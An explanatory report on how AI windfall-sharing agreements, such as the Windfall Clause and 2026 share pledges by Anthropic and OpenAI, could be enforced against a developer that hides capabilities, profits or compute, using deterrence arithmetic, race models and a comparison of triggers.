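# Enforcing an AI windfall or sharing agreement when frontier AI is developed in secret

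## What a sharing agreement promises and what secrecy can hide

A sharing agreement is a binding promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to hand over part of its gains, or some control over its systems, if a stated condition is met. It is meant for a future in which AI systems do much of the work that people now do for wages and a few companies collect most of the income. A company that signs early gives up little, because success on that scale may never come, but the public already has a claim if it does.

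The trigger is the condition that makes the obligation fall due. It can be a level of profit, a level of capability or a date. The beneficiary is the person, fund or public body that receives the share and may enforce the agreement. The verifier is whoever checks the developer's statements, whether an auditor, a regulator or an inspectorate.

The developer is the first to know that the agreement's condition has been met, and it saves money by saying nothing. A farmer who owes a landlord a share of the harvest has the same temptation, but the landlord can at least look at the field. What an AI developer produces may be stored on a drive in a building that no outsider enters.

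### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, sets out a detailed early design. It proposes that AI firms commit by contract, well before any of them expects a windfall, to donate a rising share of extreme profits. It defines a windfall as profits, before income taxes, large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy, and suggests 1% of gross world product (the world's total output in a year) as a rough line.

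A university or a state could in principle sign the agreement, but O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about private companies. The other party to the contract is the beneficiary, which they call a distributor because it receives the money and spends it or passes it on. They leave its form open but ask that it use the money effectively, answer for its decisions, give ordinary people some voice and remain acceptable to the firms that pay.

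The payment is calculated much like a progressive income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The rates below are illustrative ones from O'Keefe and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this slice | Total owed at the top of the slice, as a share of gross world product | Total owed as a share of all profits |
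|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% | about 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% | about 47% |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes one hundredth, which is 0.009% of gross world product. On the remaining 1% it owes one fifth, or 0.2%. In total, it owes 0.209% of gross world product, a little over 10% of its profits. If gross world product is $100 trillion, the firm earns $2 trillion and pays $209 billion.

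If the same firm hides half of its profits, its accounts show $1 trillion and it owes 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion. That is about 96% less than it would owe on its full profits. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a schedule in which the total owed rises smoothly, so that no firm has a sudden reason to hold its earnings just under a threshold. This works for decisions about how much to earn, but a firm deciding how much to report considers the rate on its last dollar, and every dollar hidden in the slice between 1% and 10% saves it 20 cents.

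Few companies come close to these levels. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product; Apple stood at about 0.06%. Those comparisons use profits from around 2018, and the largest technology companies have grown a great deal since. The small payments due below the 1% line accustom the firm to paying and the beneficiary to receiving, and they leave evidence that the firm meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues think it unlikely that a firm's profits would leap straight from the lowest slice to the one above 1%. But a firm that builds up its position in secret could appear to outsiders to make that leap.

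A rich company might sign because it could afford the expected cost of the promise. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, estimate that cost for a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion a year from then on. They give the firm a 1% chance of earning that much and discount the future at 10% a year, which puts the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million. (They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year; the usual division by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion, which a rich company could also afford.) For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million.

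The expected cost of signing stays low only while the firm has no private sign that a windfall is coming. If it comes to believe that it has an even chance of owing the $488 billion every year, starting next year, the expected cost rises to about $2.4 trillion at the same 10% discount rate. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, so they call the project time-sensitive. A firm that signed long ago also has more reason to hide as it privately learns that a windfall is likely, and outsiders can't observe this change.

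O'Keefe and colleagues respond to three ways a firm might evade the clause. The firm might book its profits in a subsidiary or sister company, so the contract should bind the whole corporate group and count its profits together. It might pay the money out to shareholders first, but American law allows dividends only from what is left after the firm has counted its debts, including what it owes under the clause. It might also sell the valuable AI system to a company that never signed. The sale price would then count as profit under the clause, so shareholders would lose by selling the system for less than its full value.

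Each answer assumes that somebody can see the firm's profits. The formula uses the firm's financial statements and an estimate of gross world product from a body such as the World Bank. The financial statements matter more, and the firm supplies them. If a subsidiary is left out of the accounts, its profits are not counted in the group's total, and a sale at a false price leaves no profit to share. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in the shorter paper that careful drafting can deal with some loopholes but that a contract alone probably cannot stop a firm that intends to flout it.

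### Pledges and proposals of 2026

Most proposals from companies and politicians in 2026 would transfer shares in the company rather than part of its yearly profit, which changes what a developer gains from secrecy.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the most concrete offer. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. It may add a further 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers displaced by AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

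This plan differs from the Windfall Clause in two ways. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the beneficiary is not an independent party with a contract to enforce. The board may also decline to add the extra 2%, so that part of the plan is a statement of intent. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, a Reuters report of the same day, wrote that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline and had promised details on governance and thresholds in the coming months. They put the shares dedicated to public purposes at roughly 20% of the company, including earlier pledges.

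Anthropic then went public in November. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, takes the offer price of $83 as the baseline and puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. How later thresholds are set is less clear. If each step is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise in value passes five thresholds and the fund could reach 15% of the company. If each step is 50% of the original price, the same rise passes eighteen and the fund could reach 41%. Similar clauses should state the second threshold as well as the first.

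Reports differ on whether the fund holds its 5% yet. In late October, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that shareholders still had to approve the fund once the public offering was complete. After the offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* still said Anthropic "already plans" to dedicate the 5%. UA.News, by contrast, wrote that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion, but its account is second-hand and mentions no vote. The safer reading is that the company had committed the shares but their transfer remained unconfirmed.

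Approval may not be much of an obstacle. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the fund counts as such a matter, the founders can approve it without any outside investor's support. The board decides on the extra 2% steps, and a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the directors.

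Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, from July 2026, describes an offer by OpenAI to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to a US public wealth fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens. OpenAI and White House officials had by then discussed the idea for more than a year without settling final terms. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, drawing on the Financial Times, valued a 5% stake at $42.6 billion and reported a wider ambition for the fund to hold 5% of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. It was unclear whether those companies would agree, and Congress would probably have to approve the plan.

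Senator Bernie Sanders wants to require a far larger transfer by law. His bill would impose a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares, and the public's shares would carry votes and board seats, according to Free Press Journal. The levy is not strictly a sharing agreement, because it doesn't need the developer's consent, but the state would face the same problem of finding out what it owns half of. In July 2026, the latest date for which the status of either plan is clear, OpenAI's offer was in early talks and Sanders's plan was a bill, so neither was binding.

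### Compute, training and internal deployment

What a developer can hide depends partly on the physical equipment needed to build an AI system. Compute, the processing capacity that trains or runs AI systems, comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

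A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 (a million billion) of them a second in the number format common in AI work. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses.

To train a model, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, feeds in text and other data, and has chips correct the numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The trained model can be stored as a file of these numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary storage drive.

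Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing a program or analysing an experiment. It can use the same chips as training, and one copy of the model needs only a small fraction of them. A developer can also spread inference over many sites, because separate copies have little need to communicate.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the developer's own organisation, whether or not the developer ever releases it. For example, engineers may have the model write code or plan experiments. A developer can do this without a launch, a price list, or customers who could judge how good the system is.

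The later arguments use an invented company, Larkfield, as an example. Larkfield has signed a sharing agreement that requires it to pay 10% of its yearly profits above $100 billion. It has declared 100,000 H100-equivalents to the verifier. It sells a good model to the public and keeps its best model for internal use. In the example year, its true profits are $300 billion, so it owes $20 billion. If it can make its profits look like $100 billion or less, it pays nothing.

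Larkfield could train a model and run many copies of it on its declared chips alone. Suppose the chips reach 40% of their top speed in training, which is plausible for a well-run cluster. Over 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of them could then run the trained model. If the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each parameter takes about two operations, then 10,000 chips running at a tenth of their top speed produce 2.5 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 50,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. These figures are round assumptions, but they show how large a workforce Larkfield could run on a small part of a site that the verifier already knows about.

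### Capability, gains and the project itself

Larkfield could hide what its best model can do, what it earns with that model, or the whole project, including the machines. Each kind of concealment defeats a different part of an agreement, though people often call all three "secret development."

Capability is the easiest thing to hide. Larkfield trains the model on its declared machines, perhaps even reports the size of the training run, and keeps quiet about the results. The verifier can count every chip and still not know whether the model is a modest improvement or a system that can replace most of Larkfield's own researchers. This defeats any trigger that depends on capability. If the agreement required Larkfield to accept outside supervision once a model reached a certain level, Larkfield could postpone the supervision indefinitely by not disclosing the level. A payment that depends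 on profit still works for now, because the $300 billion still passes through the accounts. But the beneficiary loses its warning, and Larkfield gains months to arrange where the profits will appear.

A developer can reduce the sum it owes by hiding its gains, even when everyone knows how capable its model is. Larkfield might hide $200 billion by letting an affiliate that appears in no group accounts use the model to trade on financial markets or license inventions. It might also sell the model's work cheaply to a friendly company and collect its reward later. Inspecting the chips would not help much in either case, because they run the same computations whoever books the income.

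An agreement that shares only profit can fail even if everything the developer reports is true. If Larkfield spends $200 billion of its earnings on further research within the year, its accounts correctly show a profit of $100 billion and it owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a badly designed schedule could lead firms to hold down their profits with unnecessary capital spending. For an AI developer, the spending may be worthwhile, because it buys a better model and a stronger position for the following year, neither of which is included in the profit figure.

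To hide the project, Larkfield would build or rent machines unknown to the verifier, through a company that nobody connects with Larkfield. Suppose the undeclared site has 30,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier could inspect the 100,000 declared ones and correctly find nothing wrong with them, but verification would miss the hidden site. Tests of declared models would also miss the hidden model, and an audit of Larkfield's books would miss the hidden company's income. A clause that binds every affiliate would still apply on paper, but the beneficiary can't claim anything from an affiliate it doesn't know exists.

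A project's existence is also the hardest thing to hide, because the project needs chips, a building, a power supply and staff, and suppliers and neighbours may notice any of them. A capability is easier to hide because only the people who have seen the test results need to stay silent.

Larkfield can combine the methods in a way that is especially awkward for a verifier. It could train its best model openly on the declared machines, copy the file, and run the copy at the undeclared site. That site would only be used for inference, so Larkfield would never need a secret cluster large enough for training. On the assumptions above, 30,000 chips would run 150,000 copies of the model, and a company outside the agreement would earn the income from their work.

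These methods would affect the 2026 share transfers in different ways. Anthropic's initial 5% does not depend on performance, so the company could not reduce the number of shares by hiding a model. The additional 2% steps depend on the company's market value, and investors cannot price in a capability they don't know about. A shareholder of Anthropic or OpenAI owns part of what that company owns, so the stake would not cover a project that insiders hold through a separate company.

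## Working out how much detection the agreement needs

A developer that has reached the trigger can pay what it owes or hide the windfall. Which is cheaper depends on three numbers. D is the sum it owes. q is the chance that a breach ends in payment, which requires the verifier to find the breach, the beneficiary to prove it and somebody to collect the money. F is what the developer then loses on top of D, such as a penalty, a fine or lost business.

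### The deterrence condition

A developer that pays loses D. A developer that hides the windfall loses D + F with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its expected loss is q(D + F). Hiding is cheaper whenever q(D + F) is less than D. In other words, breach pays unless

F ≥ D(1 − q)/q.

If D is $100 billion and q is 0.3, F must be at least 100 × 0.7/0.3, or about $233 billion, so a developer that is caught pays $333 billion in all. If q is 0.8 instead, F only has to be $25 billion.

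q can be much lower than the detection rate, because it also depends on proving the breach and collecting the penalty. If a verifier finds 70% of breaches, and the beneficiary can prove 70% of those and collect on 60% of the ones it proves, q is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29.

Damages equal to the debt never deter a breach when q is below 1. If a court orders the developer to pay only what it owed in the first place, F is zero and the expected loss from hiding is qD, which is always less than D. Even at q = 0.95, a developer that owes $100 billion saves $5 billion on average by hiding it. (Lawyers call it an efficient breach when breaking a contract costs less than keeping it.)

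In a voluntary agreement, the penalty F may be only damage to the developer's reputation. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

F is also limited, because a developer can't lose more than it has. If a court can reach $200 billion of assets and the debt is $100 billion, at most $100 billion remains for F. The condition requires q to be at least D/(D + F), so the agreement needs at least a 50% chance of detection and collection, however large a penalty the contract sets.

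### Delay and late alarms

A payment due in five years costs the developer less than the same payment today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in five years costs about 62 cents now, so F must be larger to have the same effect. The table shows the extra loss needed for a debt of $100 billion.

| Chance that the breach ends in payment (q) | F needed if payment is immediate | F needed if payment comes five years later |
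|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $900 billion | $1,511 billion |
| 0.3 | $233 billion | $437 billion |
| 0.5 | $100 billion | $222 billion |
| 0.8 | $25 billion | $101 billion |
| 1.0 | $0 | $61 billion |

The last row shows that delay alone can make a breach profitable, even when the developer is certain to pay eventually. Interest on both the debt and the penalty would cancel the gain from delay if the rate matched what the developer earns on its money. But an AI developer may earn far more than 10% by investing the hidden money in a better model. At 50% a year, $100 billion grows to about $759 billion in five years.

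The chance of detection can also grow over time. If Larkfield hides its profits every year and the verifier has a 30% chance of noticing each year, the chance that it notices at least once in five years is 83%. Late discovery helps only if the beneficiary can still claim for the earlier years, so the agreement should keep old accounts open.

Detection can come too late to be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, which either might break in secret. In one example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the resulting race is worth 1.0 to the cheat. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. With these values as D and F, the required chance of detection in time is 0.7/2.2,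 or about 32%.

That detection must happen within the response window, the time in which the other country can still act. With a window of 12 months, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a violation is good enough. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a lagging country that starts to cheat later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Monitoring therefore has to become faster, which makes it more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If the honest country also needs two months to restart its programme, this happens after 10.9 months.

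Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the idea of a window also applies to sharing agreements. For a beneficiary, the window closes when the developer has moved the money out of reach or become too powerful to sue.

Deterrence is also weaker than prevention. At the 32% detection threshold, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring under Gan's formula. A beneficiary should want more monitoring than the threshold requires if it doubts that the developer will calculate the odds correctly, or suspects that the developer cares about more than money.

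### Combining checks

A verifier can raise q by using several checks. Suppose three independent checks each catch 40% of breaches, and every breach they catch leads to payment. Each check misses 60%, so about 22% of breaches escape all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the checks together catch 78%. For a debt of $100 billion, one such check requires an F of $150 billion, while three require about $28 billion.

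Checks are independent if a breach that escapes one is no more likely than any other breach to escape the next. But checks often share a weakness. For example, a chip inspection, a power audit and a review of computer logs might all start from the developer's own list of sites, so all three would miss an unlisted site.

Suppose 30% of breaches exploit a weakness of this kind. Each check must then catch about 57% of the other breaches to catch 40% of all breaches. Together the three checks catch about 64% of all breaches instead of 78%, and the required F roughly doubles to $55 billion. Adding more checks with the same weakness could never raise the total above 70%. If the three checks all catch the same breaches, the total stays at 40%.

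Averages like these also overstate the chance of detection, because the developer chooses how to cheat. If the checks catch 78% of false accounts but only 15% of hidden sites, a developer able to do either will build a hidden site. The relevant q is then 0.15, and F must be about $567 billion. Even a crude search for hidden sites might reduce the F required, but a new check on the accounts would not.

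More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, an honest developer has a 14% chance of facing at least one false alarm. If every alarm leads to the penalty, developers have less reason to be honest, and the condition becomes F ≥ D(1 − q)/(q − f), where f is the chance of punishing an honest developer. In the example with three independent checks, the required F rises from $28 billion to $34 billion. Reviewing each alarm before imposing a penalty would lower f but take time.

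### Adding a windfall pledge to a race

The analysis so far has considered the developer alone, but its rivals also affect whether it signs and what it does afterwards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this competition. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

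The winner's level of safety equals the chance that everyone avoids a disaster. If they do, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the last case, suppose the leader has an advantage of Δ (delta) over the runner-up and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The runner-up then expects a payoff of about s − Δ from winning, against (1 − e)s from losing. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety to at most Δ/e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

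*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this race a pledge that the winner will give away a share τ (tau) of the prize. It also adds a variable called donation enmity, which measures how little the firms care about the cause that receives the donation. At a donation enmity of 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to every firm, winner or loser. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can enjoy the benefits while staying out.

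A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which gives the runner-up less reason to cut corners on safety. If d is donation enmity, the firms behave as if enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In the example above, a pledge of half the prize (τ = 0.5) with d = 0.2 reduces enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 and raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 even though it gives away half its prize, because it is much more likely to avoid disaster.

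Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining, even when they must pledge everything. Their main example has two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5. Without a clause, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58. With a full pledge, neither firm gains by overtaking the other, so both are fully safe and each expects 1 − d. They should therefore sign if d is below about 0.4. Joining becomes more attractive when there are more firms, enmity is stronger or capabilities are closer, because each of these makes the race without a clause more dangerous.

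The firms in that example sign before they know who is ahead. To see whether they would stay in the agreement after finding out, Bova and colleagues also study a "late" clause, which firms negotiate once they know everyone's capabilities. If the leader would not have been fully safe without a clause, some late clause benefits every firm whenever d is 0.5 or less. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms which signed early would rarely want to withdraw, though the leader might want a weaker pledge.

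The paper's own formulas imply that the leader would often do better without the clause. In the main example, with a full pledge and d = 0.2, the leader expects a payoff of 0.8 under the clause. It would do better without the clause if its lead were above 0.4, which happens 64% of the time when the two capabilities are random between 0 and 2. In 56% of cases the lead is at least 0.5, and the leader would be fully safe without any clause. Any pledge to a cause it values less than its own profit would then lower its payoff and bring no benefit. The losers would still want the clause, but the leader would have to pay for it.

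The model also leaves out concealment, because Bova and colleagues assume that the winner is certain to trigger the clause. They do discuss a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and reply that firms have strong reasons to find ways to commit themselves credibly. That motive is strongest before the race, because afterwards the winner has already benefited from its rivals' restraint and can only lose by paying.

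If F meets the deterrence condition, the winner pays, as assumed. If the winner instead hides the windfall, faces no penalty and pays only with probability q, its rivals respond to an expected pledge of qτ rather than τ. In the example with a pledge of half the prize, q = 0.3 reduces the expected pledge to 15% of the prize. The leader's safety is then about 0.46, compared with 0.4 without a clause and 0.72 with certain payment, so more than four-fifths of the improvement is lost. Poor detection therefore reduces what the beneficiary can expect to receive and weakens the firms' reason for signing.

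### Who controls the money

The deterrence condition also depends on how much the developer values money given to the beneficiary. If it values a donated dollar at 80 cents, a $100 billion payment is equivalent to a $20 billion loss. At q = 0.3, the necessary F falls from $233 billion to about $47 billion. A drafter might therefore be tempted to let the developer's chief executive choose where the money goes.

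A windfall clause could make the race worse if the winning company's founder directs the donations. A founder who owns 10% of a company can freely spend only that share of its profits. If the clause takes half the profits, the founder controls far more money than before, and can spend the donated part on political projects, though not on personal luxuries. Rival executives who own shares in the winner, perhaps through index funds, would receive less of the profit that would have softened their loss, and might see the donations go to causes they oppose.

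The race model shows when this matters if winners and losers can value the donations differently. Suppose the winner values the fund as highly as its own money, while its rivals consider its donations 80% as bad as a disaster. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 and a pledge of half, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.31, compared with 0.4 without the clause. Under these assumptions, the clause reduces the leader's safety whenever rivals dislike the winner's donations more than they would dislike the winner keeping the profit.

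The natural remedy is for all the firms to name the same beneficiary before any of them is ahead. An independent distributor, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would also keep the money out of the chief executive's hands, provided the company can't appoint allies to run the distributor. Board oversight is less reliable, because founders often hold enough votes to choose the directors. Anthropic's ban on political spending by its planned fund answers part of the objection, but the company owns the fund.

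### Whether openness makes a race more dangerous

A verifier raises q partly by revealing capabilities, and rivals may react badly to what they learn. In the race model with e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. Firms that discover they are nearly level therefore have the strongest reason to reduce safety. *Racing to the Precipice* presents it as surprising that information about other teams increases the danger. According to Bova and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and it is often safer when each team knows only its own than when all are public. When enmity is low, public capabilities can be safer than private ones.

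In a later model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, the effect depends on what the rivals learn. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states compete less if they learn they are far apart in the race, but that the danger grows if they learn they are close.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people take more risks when they think they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game. "Unsafe" choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

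The evidence on race position is fragile. The researchers had planned to test the effects of the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk, and found no effect of either. They looked at position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. They also didn't compare an open race with a secret one, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure does more harm than good.

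The main reply to the objection is that firms in a real race can respond to each other. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If both firms keep to that pace, there is no risk of disaster. Each holds back because the other would start to race if it saw a violation.

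Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and each firm can hide its progress for a year. A firm that races in secret gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Firms hold back regardless of the delay in detection if the danger is high enough, and race even when the delay is short if the danger is low enough. At levels of danger between these, restraint can last only if the delay stays below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

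*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, assumes that a firm that stops developing can't start again. In this model, very slow monitoring can lead both firms to race until disaster strikes. But faster monitoring can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first, expecting to learn quickly when it does. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes worthwhile again.

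Under a more radical form of openness, firms would publish their research as well as their position. Gan models three companies that immediately share every capability finding. None can get ahead, so they no longer compete for the commercial prize and they slow to the pace they would choose together. In the model, this lengthens the final period of development from 18 months to 69. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. By publishing, a company bound by a sharing agreement would also give away much of the lead that might produce its windfall.

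Detecting a breach of a sharing agreement requires less than this. Larkfield could report its best model to the verifier in confidence, which would raise q without revealing to its rivals how close the race is. Those rivals also couldn't see whether Larkfield was holding back, so confidential reports would do little to support mutual restraint unless the verifier could at least tell them when Larkfield broke an agreed limit.

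## Choosing a trigger that the developer cannot withhold

Confidential reports still depend on Larkfield choosing to make them. The agreement is easier to enforce if its trigger is an event that outsiders can see for themselves or that happens whatever Larkfield does. The main candidates are reported profit, a tested capability, the compute used in training and a fixed date. A fifth option is for Larkfield to hand over shares at signing, so no later trigger is needed.

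A fair comparison of triggers holds the expected cost to the signer constant. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm with a better chance of a windfall might promise a smaller share, because the same promise costs it more in expectation. Suppose Larkfield, when it signs, sees a 5% chance of earning $300 billion a year from next year on, and otherwise expects never to exceed $100 billion. Its promise to pay 10% of profits above $100 billion then has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. By the same reasoning, a trigger that is more likely to fire must require a smaller payment to keep the expected cost the same.

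### Reported profit

Larkfield's finance staff see its profit months before the beneficiary sees it in the accounts. In the meantime, Larkfield can spend the money or book it elsewhere.

*When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026) describes research on 77 oil, gas and mining multinationals. On average, the companies book about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in tax havens, but when a commodity boom brings a windfall, they book about 20 cents of each extra dollar there. Their affiliates in havens pay an effective tax rate of about 6%, compared with 33% in the countries where the extraction happens.

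Governments have lost revenue by taxing only profits booked locally. France expected about €200 million from its 2022 levy on energy windfalls and collected €69 million, though a bad forecast may explain some of the gap. Spain, which based its levy on turnover, raised about €1.1 billion. The two levies differed in too many ways to compare directly, but turnover is harder to shift abroad than profit.

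Chiocchetti and colleagues recommend taxing the profits of the whole multinational group, and the Windfall Clause also counts profits this way. Larkfield could still lower the profits counted by using an affiliate that its accounts leave out, or by spending the money on research. A trigger based on revenue would prevent the second method from working, because spending doesn't reduce sales. But Larkfield would then owe money even in a year when it made a loss, so it would want a lower rate.

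Market value is another possible trigger. If Larkfield is listed on a stock exchange, everyone sees its share price at the same moment, and investors may price in profits years before the company earns them. O'Keefe and colleagues call this trigger especially promising, because managers can't easily push the price down without upsetting shareholders. But the price doesn't reflect a model kept secret from investors, and an unlisted company has no daily share price.

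### A tested capability

A capability trigger might require payment once a model can do the work of most of Larkfield's researchers. Larkfield's engineers would be the first to know when a model could do this, perhaps before training had finished. They could delay the trigger by keeping the model away from the verifier. If the verifier tested it, Larkfield could dispute the tasks, the tools the model had, or what counts as "most."

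In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from training, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers use it to compare their models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic version of the scale, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a rise from 37% to 47% in the typical probability given to the correct token.

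Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI systems better. But a sharing agreement could not simply adopt his figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different companies' scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

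Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful. It measures pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but developers gain a great deal from later stages that teach a model to reason at length. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Larkfield could keep its score just short of the trigger, then make the model far more capable through later training.

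A verifier could partly solve the comparison problem by keeping a secret test text and running every developer's model on it. The threshold would still be a guess, since OpenAI says nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. Larkfield could also still leave its best model out of the test.

### Compute and fixed dates

Larkfield is also the first to know how much compute it will use, but its chip suppliers and electricity company can roughly estimate it. Suppose the trigger is a single training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield's 90-day run on its declared chips passes that level after about 30 days. To avoid the trigger, Larkfield might split the work into stages and call each one a separate run. It might also train at its undeclared site, whose 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days.

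The more serious problem is that compute is only loosely related to success. A large training run that fails still sets off the trigger, and better algorithms let later models reach the same capability with less compute.

If the trigger is a calendar date, the developer cannot withhold it. Suppose Larkfield promises to pay $1 billion every year, starting next year. The only possible disputes are about whether it has paid. But Larkfield would owe the same amount whether it failed or took over half the economy, so the public would get no larger share of the windfall that the agreement exists to distribute. Making the payment a percentage of profit would tie it to Larkfield's success, but would also give Larkfield a reason to hide its profits.

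Shares handed over at signing avoid some of this compromise. A cost of $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion today at a 10% discount rate. If Larkfield is worth $500 billion when it signs, $10 billion buys the beneficiary 2% of the company.

The table compares the five triggers in the example year, when Larkfield's true profits are $300 billion. The last column shows the case where Larkfield trains its best model on declared chips but hides the model's capabilities, and moves $200 billion of profit to an affiliate outside its accounts. The capability trigger has a 5% chance of firing when Larkfield signs, and the compute trigger has a 50% chance.

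| Trigger | Who sees it first | Promise costing $1 billion a year in expectation | Result if Larkfield is honest | Result if Larkfield hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit above $100 billion | Larkfield | 10% of the excess | Fires: $20 billion | Does not fire |
| Model able to replace most of its researchers | Larkfield | $20 billion a year | Fires: $20 billion | Does not fire |
| Training run above 10^26 FLOP | Larkfield, with clues for suppliers | $2 billion a year | Fires: $2 billion | Fires: $2 billion |
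| Fixed date | Everyone at once | $1 billion a year | Fires: $1 billion | Fires: $1 billion |
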